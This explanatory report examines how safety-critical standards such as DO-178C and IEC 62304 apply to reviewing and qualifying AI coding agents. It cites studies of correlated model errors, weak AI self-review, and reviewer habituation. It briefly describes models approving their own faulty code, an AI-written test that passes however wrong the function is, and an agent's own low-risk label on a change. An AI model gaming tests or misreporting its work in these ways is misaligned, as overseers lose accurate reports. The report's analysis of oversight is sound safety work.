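In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They used the same specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs attempted, 48 passed the initial 200 tests. When those 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

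Using different agent systems gave less protection against shared failures than a team might hope. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs had at least one failure. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. If the points are almost in a line, the difference in size can be enormous.

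Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. However, one program caused more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. When at least two programs in a group shared a mistake, the group gave the wrong answer.

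This matters for review because a reviewer who would have calculated the wrong circle will probably approve code that does so.

### Whether a second AI model counts as independent

DO-178C's definition of independent verification calls for a person or a tool, so an avionics developer would have to justify a second AI model as a tool. Teams outside aviation can ask, more practically, whether a second model finds mistakes that the first one missed.

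Different models probably share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined models' answers, largely to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

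*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI review more directly. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then plant five errors in each. Claude and three models from two other companies reviewed the results in 900 sessions.

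Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the planted errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and that small difference could have been due to chance. The mixed pair may have beaten the two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because the pair used two different models.

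Starting a new session made no significant difference to Claude's score, which was 27.1% in the session where it had done the writing and 28.6% in a new one. Song's score combines how many planted errors a reviewer finds with how many of its reports are correct. On code alone, Claude in a new session scored higher than any of the other models.

These results call for caution because Song could not check Claude's review records against its original output, and a program rather than a person decided which reports matched the planted errors. Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, so approval by two models is far from proof that a change is fine.

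### When a model reviews its own code

A model may review its own code badly because it is biased towards its own work, or because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. The evidence for this bias is mixed.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from elsewhere. This blind spot averaged 64.5%. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced it by 89%, so the models were often capable of finding the errors.

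But Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found that models that had written a draft were no more likely to reject valid corrections to it than models that had not. The test used text rather than code, and an automatic checker had confirmed that each correction worked.

A model that prefers its own code may be responding to the code's style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions 63% and 64% of the time. Claude tended to choose code that came with documentation, and its preference for its own code was no longer significant once the researchers evened out such surface features.

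Shared misunderstandings look like the more serious problem. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) asked 11 models to convert short pieces of code from Python 2 to its successor, Python 3, without changing what the code did. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so unchanged code can run normally and return a different answer.

In 262 cases, converting deliberately tricky code silently changed its behaviour. The researchers gave the old and new code to the model that had done the conversion, without identifying the new version's author. The models approved 83 of the 262 conversions, or 31.7%. Some models caught all their own mistakes, but one approved all of its own. In one case, that model correctly explained how division differs between the two versions, then concluded that the behaviour was the same.

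Several of the models were already old, so the average is weak evidence about the best current reviewers. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether another model would have caught more, but a different model might not be enough, because the models tended to fail on the same pieces of code. Running the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs would have exposed the changes without relying on a model to analyze division correctly.

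### People as reviewers

An engineer who gives an agent a task, corrects its plan and submits the result is arguably the developer, and therefore not an independent reviewer, even though the agent wrote the code. A mistake in the engineer's instructions will look correct to that engineer when it appears in the code, so a colleague should do the review.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as they see more AI-written changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during much of this period.

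Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, and the rise in approvals did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than calendar time. But they had no direct measure of code quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

The problem may extend to changes written by people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source projects for AI research and development, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for changes both with and without signs of AI use. This suggests that the volume of code is reducing the attention each line gets, although the number of comments does not measure how carefully someone read the code.

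People can also be too suspicious of AI. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two AI-written fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes, and let them choose again. Participants tended to switch to the fix with the human label, although the code had not changed.

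None of these three studies of reviewers planted faults in AI-written changes and counted how many of the faults people caught as the volume of changes grew. The studies give a team reason to worry about its human reviewers, but the team can't use them to estimate how many mistakes those reviewers will miss.

### From least to most independent

The list below ranks seven ways of reviewing an agent's change by how independent they are, not by the reviewer's skill. A strong model in a new session may still find more mistakes than a tired colleague. No experiment has compared all seven, so the order is partly a judgement.

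1. The same model checks the change in the session where it wrote it. It still has all the assumptions it made while writing.
2. The same model checks the change in a new session, with the requirements but without the earlier conversation. Any misunderstanding that comes from its training remains.
3. A different model, preferably from another company, checks the change. It will probably find some different mistakes, but it may share the ones that come from difficult or ambiguous requirements.
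4. A different model writes tests from the requirements before it sees the code. The code cannot influence how it reads the requirements, though it may misread them in the same way.
5. The engineer who gave the agent the task reads the change. This brings in human judgement, but not a fresh view of the instructions.
6. A different person reads the change along with the agent's explanation and tests. The explanation may persuade the reviewer to accept the agent's interpretation of the task.
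7. A different person works from the requirements, decides what the code should do and how to test it, and only then reads the change. This is the closest to what DO-178C asks for at Levels A and B, but if the requirements themselves are wrong, this reviewer may still approve the wrong code.

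## When a tool or an AI agent writes or checks the code

Under DO-178C, a tool may do work that a person would otherwise do, but the developer may first have to qualify the tool. Tool qualification means gaining enough confidence in a tool to rely on its output without checking it in full. A tool needs qualification only if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output.

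Developers seldom qualify their compilers, for example, even though a faulty one could put a mistake in any program, because they test the compiled program against its requirements anyway. They usually do qualify the tool that measures structural coverage, because nobody will check by hand which lines the tests ran. Rapita Systems likewise tells its customers that they need to qualify a commercial testing tool if they don't plan to review its output manually.

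### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C sets out when a developer must qualify a tool, and a separate standard, DO-330, covers how. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this method. Pothon (2013) writes in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that the committee wanted to encourage tool use because tools may be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, but that a tool had to be at least as dependable as the manual work it replaced.

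DO-178C sorts tools by what could go wrong if nobody checks their output. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* gives the three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert a mistake.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates a check and could miss a mistake, and the developer also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other work.
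- **Criterion 3:** the tool could miss a mistake, but the developer relies on it only for the check it performs.

Suppose a tool searches source code for places where the program might divide by zero. If it only replaces a reviewer's search for such places, it falls under criterion 3. If the developer also skips the tests that feed zeros into the program, or removes the code that guards against division by zero, it falls under criterion 2.

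The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| If nobody checks its output, the tool could | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a mistake (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a mistake, and other work is dropped or reduced (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
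| Miss a mistake, with all other work still done (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A checking tool gets a low grade because it can do harm only if the code already contains a mistake and every other check misses it too. Pothon describes these checks as a series of filters. Criterion 2 is stricter at Levels A and B because the developer relies on one filter to justify removing another.

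At every TQL, the tool's user writes down what the tool has to do, installs it where it will run, and tests it there. At TQL-4, someone must also write requirements for all of the tool's functions, including any the user doesn't need, and verify that the tool meets them. At TQL-1, the work approaches what DO-178C requires for Level A software. Developers have to qualify a tool again for each project, although many vendors sell kits with test cases and expected results that save much of the work.

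### Three uses of an AI agent

A coding agent could write the code, write the tests or approve a review. The table applies the three criteria to each use.

| What the agent does | What people do with the output | Criterion | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Complete all the required verification | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Writes code | Skip some of the required verification | 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-3 |
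| Writes tests | Review the tests as the level requires | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Writes tests | Run them without reviewing them | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Approves a code review | Accept the approval in place of a person's | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Approves a code review | Also drop some tests because of the approval | 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

An avionics developer can therefore use an unqualified agent to write Level A code, provided that people and qualified tools do all the Level A verification. This means the agent saves time only on writing the code. At Level D, no objective requires anyone to review the source code, so an agent's code could reach an aircraft without anyone having read it, as long as the finished program passed its requirements-based tests.

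Tests are easy to underestimate because they aren't part of the software that flies. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of an AI-written test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test compares the function's output with an expected temperature, but it gets that temperature by calling the same function again, so it passes however wrong the function is. A reviewer would probably notice this when reading the test, but couldn't see it from a list of passes.

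The lowest grade, TQL-5, makes sense for an agent that approves a review if the tests and other reviews still happen and are likely to catch the errors the agent misses. They are much less likely to catch those errors if the same model wrote the code and the tests. The table of TQLs does not reflect this, because it grades each use of a tool separately.

The rule also doesn't depend on how hard an output is to check. A person may sign the review of a 5,000-line change after only skimming it. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) accounts for this difficulty. It classifies uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by how much the model does by itself, how much its output affects, and how observable that output is.

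### What the aviation regulators have said

EASA (2026) applied much the same rule to AI in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation regulators in September. It proposed that regulators use a risk-based filter to decide which AI tools need qualification. A tool might not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

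The word "independently" in EASA's paper could matter at Level C, where DO-178C lets developers verify their own work. The engineer who directed an agent could also check its code, but on a strict reading of the paper, that would not be enough to avoid qualifying the agent. However, the paper is a contribution to discussion, not a rule, and it covers AI in aviation generally, so its few sentences on tools do not settle the matter for software developers.

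The FAA's position is less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 holds companies responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or documents and to discuss it early, with a draft due by the end of 2024. It also gave high priority to research on using language models to write software, test it and trace its requirements. It thought the models might do this work with more assurance than people, who also make mistakes, but warned that the models could invent material or fail to meet some criteria.

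One principle in the FAA's roadmap is to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". The FAA was thinking mainly of systems on board aircraft, and worried that talking about AI as if it were a person blurs who is responsible. The same concern applies to an AI reviewer, and is another reason to treat its approval as a tool's output rather than a second person's opinion.

The FAA may also use AI itself. Daleo (2026) reported in *Bedford* in November that the FAA's administrator had named certification projects among the possible uses the agency was exploring. Those uses concern the agency's own work, not how applicants should qualify their tools.

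### Whether developers could qualify an AI tool

Some people in the industry think AI tools can't be qualified yet. Seres, whose company Astra Labs offers a system for AI-assisted process checks, calls qualification "currently not feasible" for language models. He recommends tracking everything that AI generates and whether someone has reviewed it. Charrier (2026), of the avionics supplier Wind River, argues in *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are probabilistic and don't fit a process built around predictable tools. Charrier wants a person to stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

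There are three main reasons to doubt that an AI tool could be qualified, and they are not equally strong.

**A model may give different answers to the same question**, so it may fail a test it passed before. Developers can remove much of this variation by fixing the model's version, settings and computing environment. But a repeatable tool can still be wrong, and a small change in the wording of a requirement might change its answer. It is harder to infer from a set of tests how the model will perform on new code.

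Suppose a developer gives an AI reviewer 1,000 faulty pieces of code and it catches every fault. If its true miss rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of catching them all, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The developer could therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 0.3%, but only for code and faults similar to those in the test.

That might be good enough, because qualification is meant to provide at least as much confidence as the activity the tool replaces, and human reviewers also miss mistakes and vary from day to day. But DO-178C does not give a miss rate for human reviewers, so the developer would have to measure one as well. DO-330 is also designed to show that a tool meets its requirements, rather than to compare it with people.

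**The model changes.** If a qualified tool or its operating environment changes, the FAA expects the developer to analyse the effects and do any reverification needed. A model that its supplier updates without notice would be very hard to keep qualified. An agent's instructions and the other programs it can use are also part of the tool, so changing either could require more work. This doesn't by itself prevent qualification. A developer could run a downloadable model on its own computers and keep it unchanged for years, but would miss later improvements.

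**Nobody has a complete specification of the tool.** This seems to be the strongest reason, at least from TQL-4 upwards. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose language model does, let alone trace each function to a part of its design. At TQL-5, users have to specify only the functions they need. "Report every variable that the program never uses" would be a workable requirement, because a tester can prepare examples with definite right answers. "Find code that is based on a misunderstanding of its requirements" would not be workable, although developers would most want a reviewer to catch that kind of mistake.

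A developer might eventually qualify an AI tool at TQL-5 for a narrow check, but an ordinary program can often do the same check at lower cost and be easier to justify.

Another approach is to qualify the tool that checks the AI's work instead of the AI itself. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* (2026) promotes GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI-written code with formal proof. If the proof tool is sound and the developer has chosen the right properties to prove, it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the code.

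New standards may help. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for ED-324/ARP6983, the aviation industry's AI standard. That standard mainly concerns AI inside aviation products, so it may not settle how to qualify a coding agent.

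### Tools for medical device software

IEC 62304 has no equivalent of the five TQLs. Manufacturers have to plan and control the tools they use for software whose failure could do more harm, but the main requirement to validate tools comes from ISO 13485, the quality management standard. Before a manufacturer first uses software in its quality management system, it must validate that use, and repeat the validation after changes where appropriate. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

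The FDA takes a similar approach in *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*, its final guidance of September 2025. It covers software that manufacturers use to make devices or run their quality systems, but not software that is part of a device. A manufacturer identifies what it will use the software for, judges the risk if the software fails, chooses suitable checks and keeps a record. The risk is high if a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. High-risk uses call for more rigorous testing, often from a written script, while informal testing may be enough for others.

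The guidance's reasoning can be applied to coding agents, although it was not written specifically for them. If an agent drafts code for an infusion pump and programmers then review and test it, a mistake by the agent will probably not reach a patient. But a mistake could lead directly to an overdose if the agent alone decides whether the dose calculation has passed its tests.

This is close to the DO-178C rule, since the risk depends largely on what happens to the output. But the manufacturer has more freedom to decide how much evidence is enough, and an auditor may disagree.

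### AI-written code and safety coding rules

From Level C upwards, DO-178C requires source code to follow the developer's coding standard. For C++, many developers use MISRA C++, a set of rules that forbids confusing or risky constructions. Ordinary analysis tools can check code against most of these rules automatically.

In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots to write C++ code that calculates checksums, which computers use to detect corrupted data. Umer asked for code that was "100% compliant" with the MISRA C++ coding rules, then used an analysis tool to check each program against the 2008 edition.

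| Chatbot | Lines of code | Rule violations | Did it compile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No, two errors |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

None of the programs complied, and the one with the fewest violations did not compile. A low violation count is therefore weak evidence that code works.

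The totals also exaggerate some differences. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of sample data, where the tool counted the same conversion repeatedly. Only one violation of a mandatory rule was in the checksum calculations, and ChatGPT fixed it when Umer pointed it out.

The experiment used one prompt and one short program from each chatbot, and all five models are now old. A current coding agent can run the analysis tool itself and correct the code until no violations remain, so a repeat might give very different results. Even so, asking for compliant code is not evidence that the code complies. A developer can get that evidence with little effort by running an ordinary, qualified checking tool, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

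Passing such a check would not show that the checksums were correct. Code can follow every MISRA rule and still do the wrong thing.

### When one agent writes the requirements, the code and the tests

Suppose an infusion pump lets patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button, and doctors want it to deliver "no more than 4 mg in an hour". They mean any period of 60 minutes, but an agent applies the limit to each hour on the clock and writes a detailed requirement to reset the running total at 10:00, 11:00 and so on.

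The agent then writes code that does this and a test for it. In the test, the simulated patient receives 4 mg between 10:05 and 10:30. The pump blocks another dose at 10:50 and allows one at 11:00. The test passes, but a real patient could receive 4 mg just before 11:00 and another 4 mg just after, which is twice the intended limit within a few minutes.

All the evidence looks good. The code meets its detailed requirement, every requirement has a test, and the tests could reach full structural coverage. A formal proof that the code meets the detailed requirement would also succeed.

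Deliberately breaking the code to see whether the test fails would not reveal the problem either. That method is useful for finding empty tests like the one in Seres's example, which would keep passing whatever happened to the temperature function. The pump's test would fail if someone removed the reset at 11:00, as a good test should, but its expected answer is wrong.

A reviewer is most likely to catch the mistake by comparing the detailed requirement with the doctors' original words, because every later document matches the one before it. If a team has time for only one human review of an agent's work, this comparison is probably more useful than reading the code.

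Using separate agents for the requirements, code and tests would help only if each agent worked from the original request. If an agent wrote tests from the first agent's detailed requirement, a mistake in that requirement would carry over into the tests. Even agents that all worked from the original request might make the same mistake.

A person can also write down a few expected results before the agent starts. For this pump, one would be enough: if the patient receives 4 mg at 10:55, the pump must refuse another dose at 11:00.

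## Rechecking software after a change

DO-178C and IEC 62304 grade software items, such as the program that calculates an infusion pump's dose. A team that reviews a coding agent's work has to grade changes instead. An item keeps its grade for years, but a single change may modify several items with different grades and may also affect items it does not modify.

Both standards require the developer to work out what a change can affect. Avionics developers call this a change impact analysis. The developer then has to recheck each affected item as thoroughly as its grade requires. A developer who changes ten lines of a Level A program does not have to repeat all of the original verification, but whatever they do repeat has to meet Level A.

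### Tracing the effects of a change

Section 12 of DO-178C covers changes to software that a regulator has already approved. The developer must verify the parts it changed and the parts those changes affect. Under EASA's AMC 20-115D, the developer analyses the change, does the verification that the analysis shows is needed, and summarises the results in documents for the regulator.

The FAA's *Order 8110.49* (2003) went into more detail, listing ten analyses to carry out where relevant. The table applies them to a hypothetical change to the airliner speed warning described earlier. The developer wants the warning to wait for five successive high readings instead of three, to reduce false alarms.

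| Analysis | Question about the speed warning |
|---|---|
| Traceability | Which requirements, design documents, code and tests mention three readings? |
| Data flow | Does any other component use the warning signal or the count of readings? |
| Control flow | Does the change affect which components run, or in what order? |
| Timing | Does the warning still come on in time, and do other tasks still finish on time? |
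| Memory | Is there still enough spare memory? |
| Input and output | Does the change put more load on shared data lines or devices? |
| Development environment | Has the compiler, or any of its settings, changed since the last version? |
| Operational characteristics | Does the change affect limits, filters or the handling of faults? |
| Required maintenance | Will mechanics need a new or different periodic check? |
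| Partitioning | Do the barriers between software items still work? |

The software takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, so two more readings delay the warning by 100 milliseconds. The high-level requirement allows one second, so it can probably stay as it is, but the low-level requirement and its tests have to change.

The order also gave examples of margins that should worry a developer, such as less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time left free after a change.

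This list is no longer official, because the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (Order 8110.49A, 2018) dropped the chapter on change impact analysis. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) has a shorter list, offered as advice rather than guidance. It covers changes to the software level, tools, hardware, settings, interfaces, requirements, design and code. It also includes a reminder to consider anything that the change affects but does not modify.

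Affected parts may need less work than modified ones. For some older software, the 2003 order let developers skip new structural coverage measurements inside a component that was affected but unchanged. They still had to test the affected functions against their requirements and check how the component exchanged data and control with other components. Jama Software reports that ARP4754B now classifies each element of a system as new, modified, affected, or unmodified and unaffected.

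Software may need rechecking even if nobody has edited it. The FAA gives the example of moving an air data computer, which works out speed and altitude, from a piston aircraft flying below 14,500 feet to a business jet flying at 50,000 feet. The original tests may provide little evidence of how the same code will perform at that height.

### Major and minor changes

Aviation regulators classify changes as major or minor, but these words have different meanings here than they do for failure conditions. Under the EU rules in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects its airworthiness or environmental performance. Every other change is major.

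If a failure of the software could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect, EASA normally counts any of these as a major change:

- The developer changes the compiled code of Level A or Level B software, unless it only varies a parameter within a range it has already verified.
- The software moves up or down from Level A, B or C.
- The developer makes deep changes to the compiled code of Level C software, for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

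One new instruction in a Level A program can therefore make a change major. The FAA's 2003 order ruled out counting lines of code to decide that a change was minor. The size of a change is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. On the 737 MAX, raising one limit in MCAS mattered far more than completely rewriting some maintenance messages would have.

The category mainly determines who has to approve the change. EASA approves most major changes, and a company with an EASA design approval can usually approve its own minor ones. A manufacturer may ask EASA to reclassify a major change as minor, but must justify the request. It should record its reasons for every classification and consult EASA if in doubt.

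In the United States, the 2003 order let manufacturers propose the category of a change, but the FAA or an engineer acting on its behalf had to agree. Until they agreed, equipment with a change proposed as minor was not to be installed on aircraft in service. This precaution is also useful for AI agents, because an agent's description of its own change as low-risk is only a proposal.

In aviation, classifying a change as minor reduces the regulator's involvement, but the manufacturer still has to verify the change. The software level influences both the regulator's involvement and the amount of verification, but these are separate decisions. Teams that grade pull requests often use one label to decide both who approves a change and how much to test it, so a "low-risk" change gets a less senior approver and fewer tests.

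### Changes to medical device software

IEC 62304 covers similar work in three parts, including clause 6 on maintenance and clause 8.2 on change control. Clause 6 requires the manufacturer to collect and evaluate reports about released software, analyse how each proposed change would affect that software and the systems connected to it, and repeat any development tasks the change makes necessary. Clause 8.2 requires approval before a change is made and new verification wherever the change has invalidated earlier results.

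Clause 7.4 requires the manufacturer, for every class, to consider whether the change could contribute to a hazardous situation in a new way and whether new safeguards are needed. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must also consider whether the change could interfere with existing safeguards.

A change can also alter the software's safety class. Suppose an infusion pump has a separate screen that only lists past infusions, and the manufacturer has justified putting it in Class A. A programmer then adds a button that repeats the last dose. The screen can now cause an overdose, so Class A and its lighter checks are no longer justified.

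These checks also apply to changes classed as maintenance. IEC 62304 covers both development and maintenance, and clause 6 requires the manufacturer to return to the development tasks for the software's class. The standard's explanatory notes allow a smaller process than full development for urgent fixes, but the manufacturer must still analyse the risks and verify the result. Maintenance needs these checks because a tenfold overdose is equally dangerous whether the error came from the original code or a bug fix.

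The FDA's 2002 guidance on software validation attributed 242 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. Of these, 192 (79%) involved a defect introduced by a change made after the software's first release. The figures are old, but they show that approval of the first version is weak evidence that later ones are safe. They don't show that a changed line is more dangerous than an original one, because products may go through years of changes.

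### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

The A320's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) help control its pitch and roll. According to the first notice from US investigators, published in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, the nose-down movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. It probably happened as control switched from one ELAC to another.

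On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to radiation from solar flares. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the warning, which says that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

The same day, EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The fix was to return to an earlier version, L103+. EASA also barred airlines from installing the L104 combination on any aircraft that did not already have it. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, but Flying's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* soon reported that fewer than 100 still needed the modification.

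The NTSB issued a preliminary report on the JetBlue incident in January 2026. Its account, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) republishes, refers to a preliminary assessment by Airbus that identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor". It gives no cause and describes the investigation as ongoing.

Since the remedy was an earlier version, a later change probably introduced the vulnerability. In the System Safety mailing list discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor found it baffling that someone "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". None of these accounts explains what Airbus changed in L104 or how it analysed the change. Airbus may have missed something that its analysis should have caught, or the weakness may have been very hard to foresee.

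The recall shows the value of good version records. Airlines could find the affected computers by version number, and Airbus had an earlier version that EASA would accept. A team that uses coding agents also needs version records and an acceptable earlier version, although going back to it won't restore data that the new version has damaged.

### A change takes the grade of what it can reach

The standards' rules for software items suggest how to grade a whole change, though neither standard does so itself. DO-178C requires the developer to recheck each affected item at that item's level. For a group of items, IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to follow the processes for the highest class in the group unless it documents a rationale for using a lower one. A pull request is much like such a group, because the reviewer accepts or rejects it as a whole.

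**A change should therefore start with the grade of the most critical item it can reach, and anyone who wants a lower grade should have to show a reason.**

This is stricter than DO-178C in one respect, because an avionics developer can do Level A work on one affected item and Level D work on another in the same release. A software team can avoid much of the extra work by asking the agent to split its work into separate pull requests.

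Suppose a payroll system has a function that calculates the length of a shift from its start and end times. The page that shows monthly totals crashes whenever someone has forgotten to clock out. An agent fixes the crash by adding one line that makes the function return zero hours if there is no end time. The page now works and all its tests pass.

The payroll program uses the same function. Before the change, if a shift had no end time, the program rejected it and prompted a clerk for the correct time. Now the program accepts the shift as zero hours. Someone who worked eight hours at $25 an hour loses $200, and the clerk never sees an error message.

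A search for the function's callers would have revealed the connection in seconds. The pay program's tests might not have revealed it if every shift in them has an end time. The change should therefore start with the pay program's grade, even though the change is one line long and its description mentions only the totals page.

The change could get the page's lower grade if the agent moved the new line into the page's own code and left the shared function alone, provided the page has no way to alter the pay records. A lower grade would also be justified if the team could prove that the program hasn't changed. For example, if the agent edited only a comment, the team could compile the old and new versions with the same settings and check that the results are identical. "It's only a bug fix" doesn't justify a lower grade, because it describes the purpose of the change rather than what it can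 affect.

The team also has to consider what the software can reach after the change. EASA's examples of major changes include a new data link between an aircraft's control systems and the airline's less secure information systems, if the link creates a risk that needs mitigation. There may have been no route between those systems for earlier checks to find.

In a system where everything shares code and data, the rule may start nearly every change at the top grade, so the grades don't help reviewers decide what to read first. The team then has to separate the critical parts better or carefully review a lot of changes.

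Missing a connection is more dangerous, because the change then gets too low a grade and nobody notices. A search for function calls won't find another program that reads the same database table, and it would not have found the battery that Tandem's insulin pump shared with its radio. If the team can't tell how far a change reaches, it has not yet justified the lower grade.

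## Whether higher levels produce safer software

Airliner software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors has a very good safety record. The record alone does not prove that the standard made the software safe, or that Level A software has fewer faults than Level B software. The difference between levels matters most to anyone copying them, because grading is worthwhile only if the checks required at higher levels catch more mistakes. There is very little direct evidence comparing faults across levels.

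### The accident record

Dewi Daniels, a specialist in avionics software, gave a common version of the safety claim in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014). When more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, Daniels wrote that "no hull loss accidents in passenger service have been ascribed to software failure". A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or leaves it not worth repairing. Rushby makes nearly the same claim in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, but refers to crashes and "software error". Levy and Perl (2026) repeat the claim in *Bounding the Black Box* to argue that AI regulation should learn from aviation.

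These claims leave out military and cargo flights, and accidents that hurt people without destroying the aircraft. Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries, and several lesser incidents, in which software was involved.

The claims also depend on what counts as a software failure. On the 737 MAX, software repeatedly pushed the nose down before two crashes that killed 346 people. In the mailing list discussion *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels argued there was no evidence that this software had failed to meet its requirements, which were themselves unsafe.

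Daniels (2020) therefore worded the claim more carefully. He wrote that no hull loss in passenger service had come from software that implemented its requirements incorrectly, but that several fatal accidents had come from software that correctly implemented unsafe requirements. He cited the 737 MAX crashes and the 1993 Warsaw accident, in which an Airbus A320 overran the runway.

The later wording is better because it matches what DO-178C covers. The record is strong evidence that certified software rarely departs from its requirements in a way that destroys an airliner, but weaker evidence that the software is safe. Rushby found that essentially all the flight software failures in incident reports came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors.

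This makes the value of Level A hard to judge. The two objectives it adds to Level B both concern the code and its tests, and faulty code has not caused these accidents. The accident record doesn't show whether the checks on code have prevented accidents from faulty code or whether less checking would have been enough.

Pilots also deserve some of the credit. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 whose air data unit failed and upset its flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. On the other hand, counting only accidents leaves out the lives that software saves. Rushby notes that terrain warning systems, which would be impossible without software, have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Such crashes used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

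### Whether the standard deserves the credit

Careful developers might follow the standard closely and also write safe software, even if the standard isn't what makes it safe. Graydon and Holloway raise this possibility in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, their account of a 2014 workshop on testing whether safety standards work. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software even if no standard were required.

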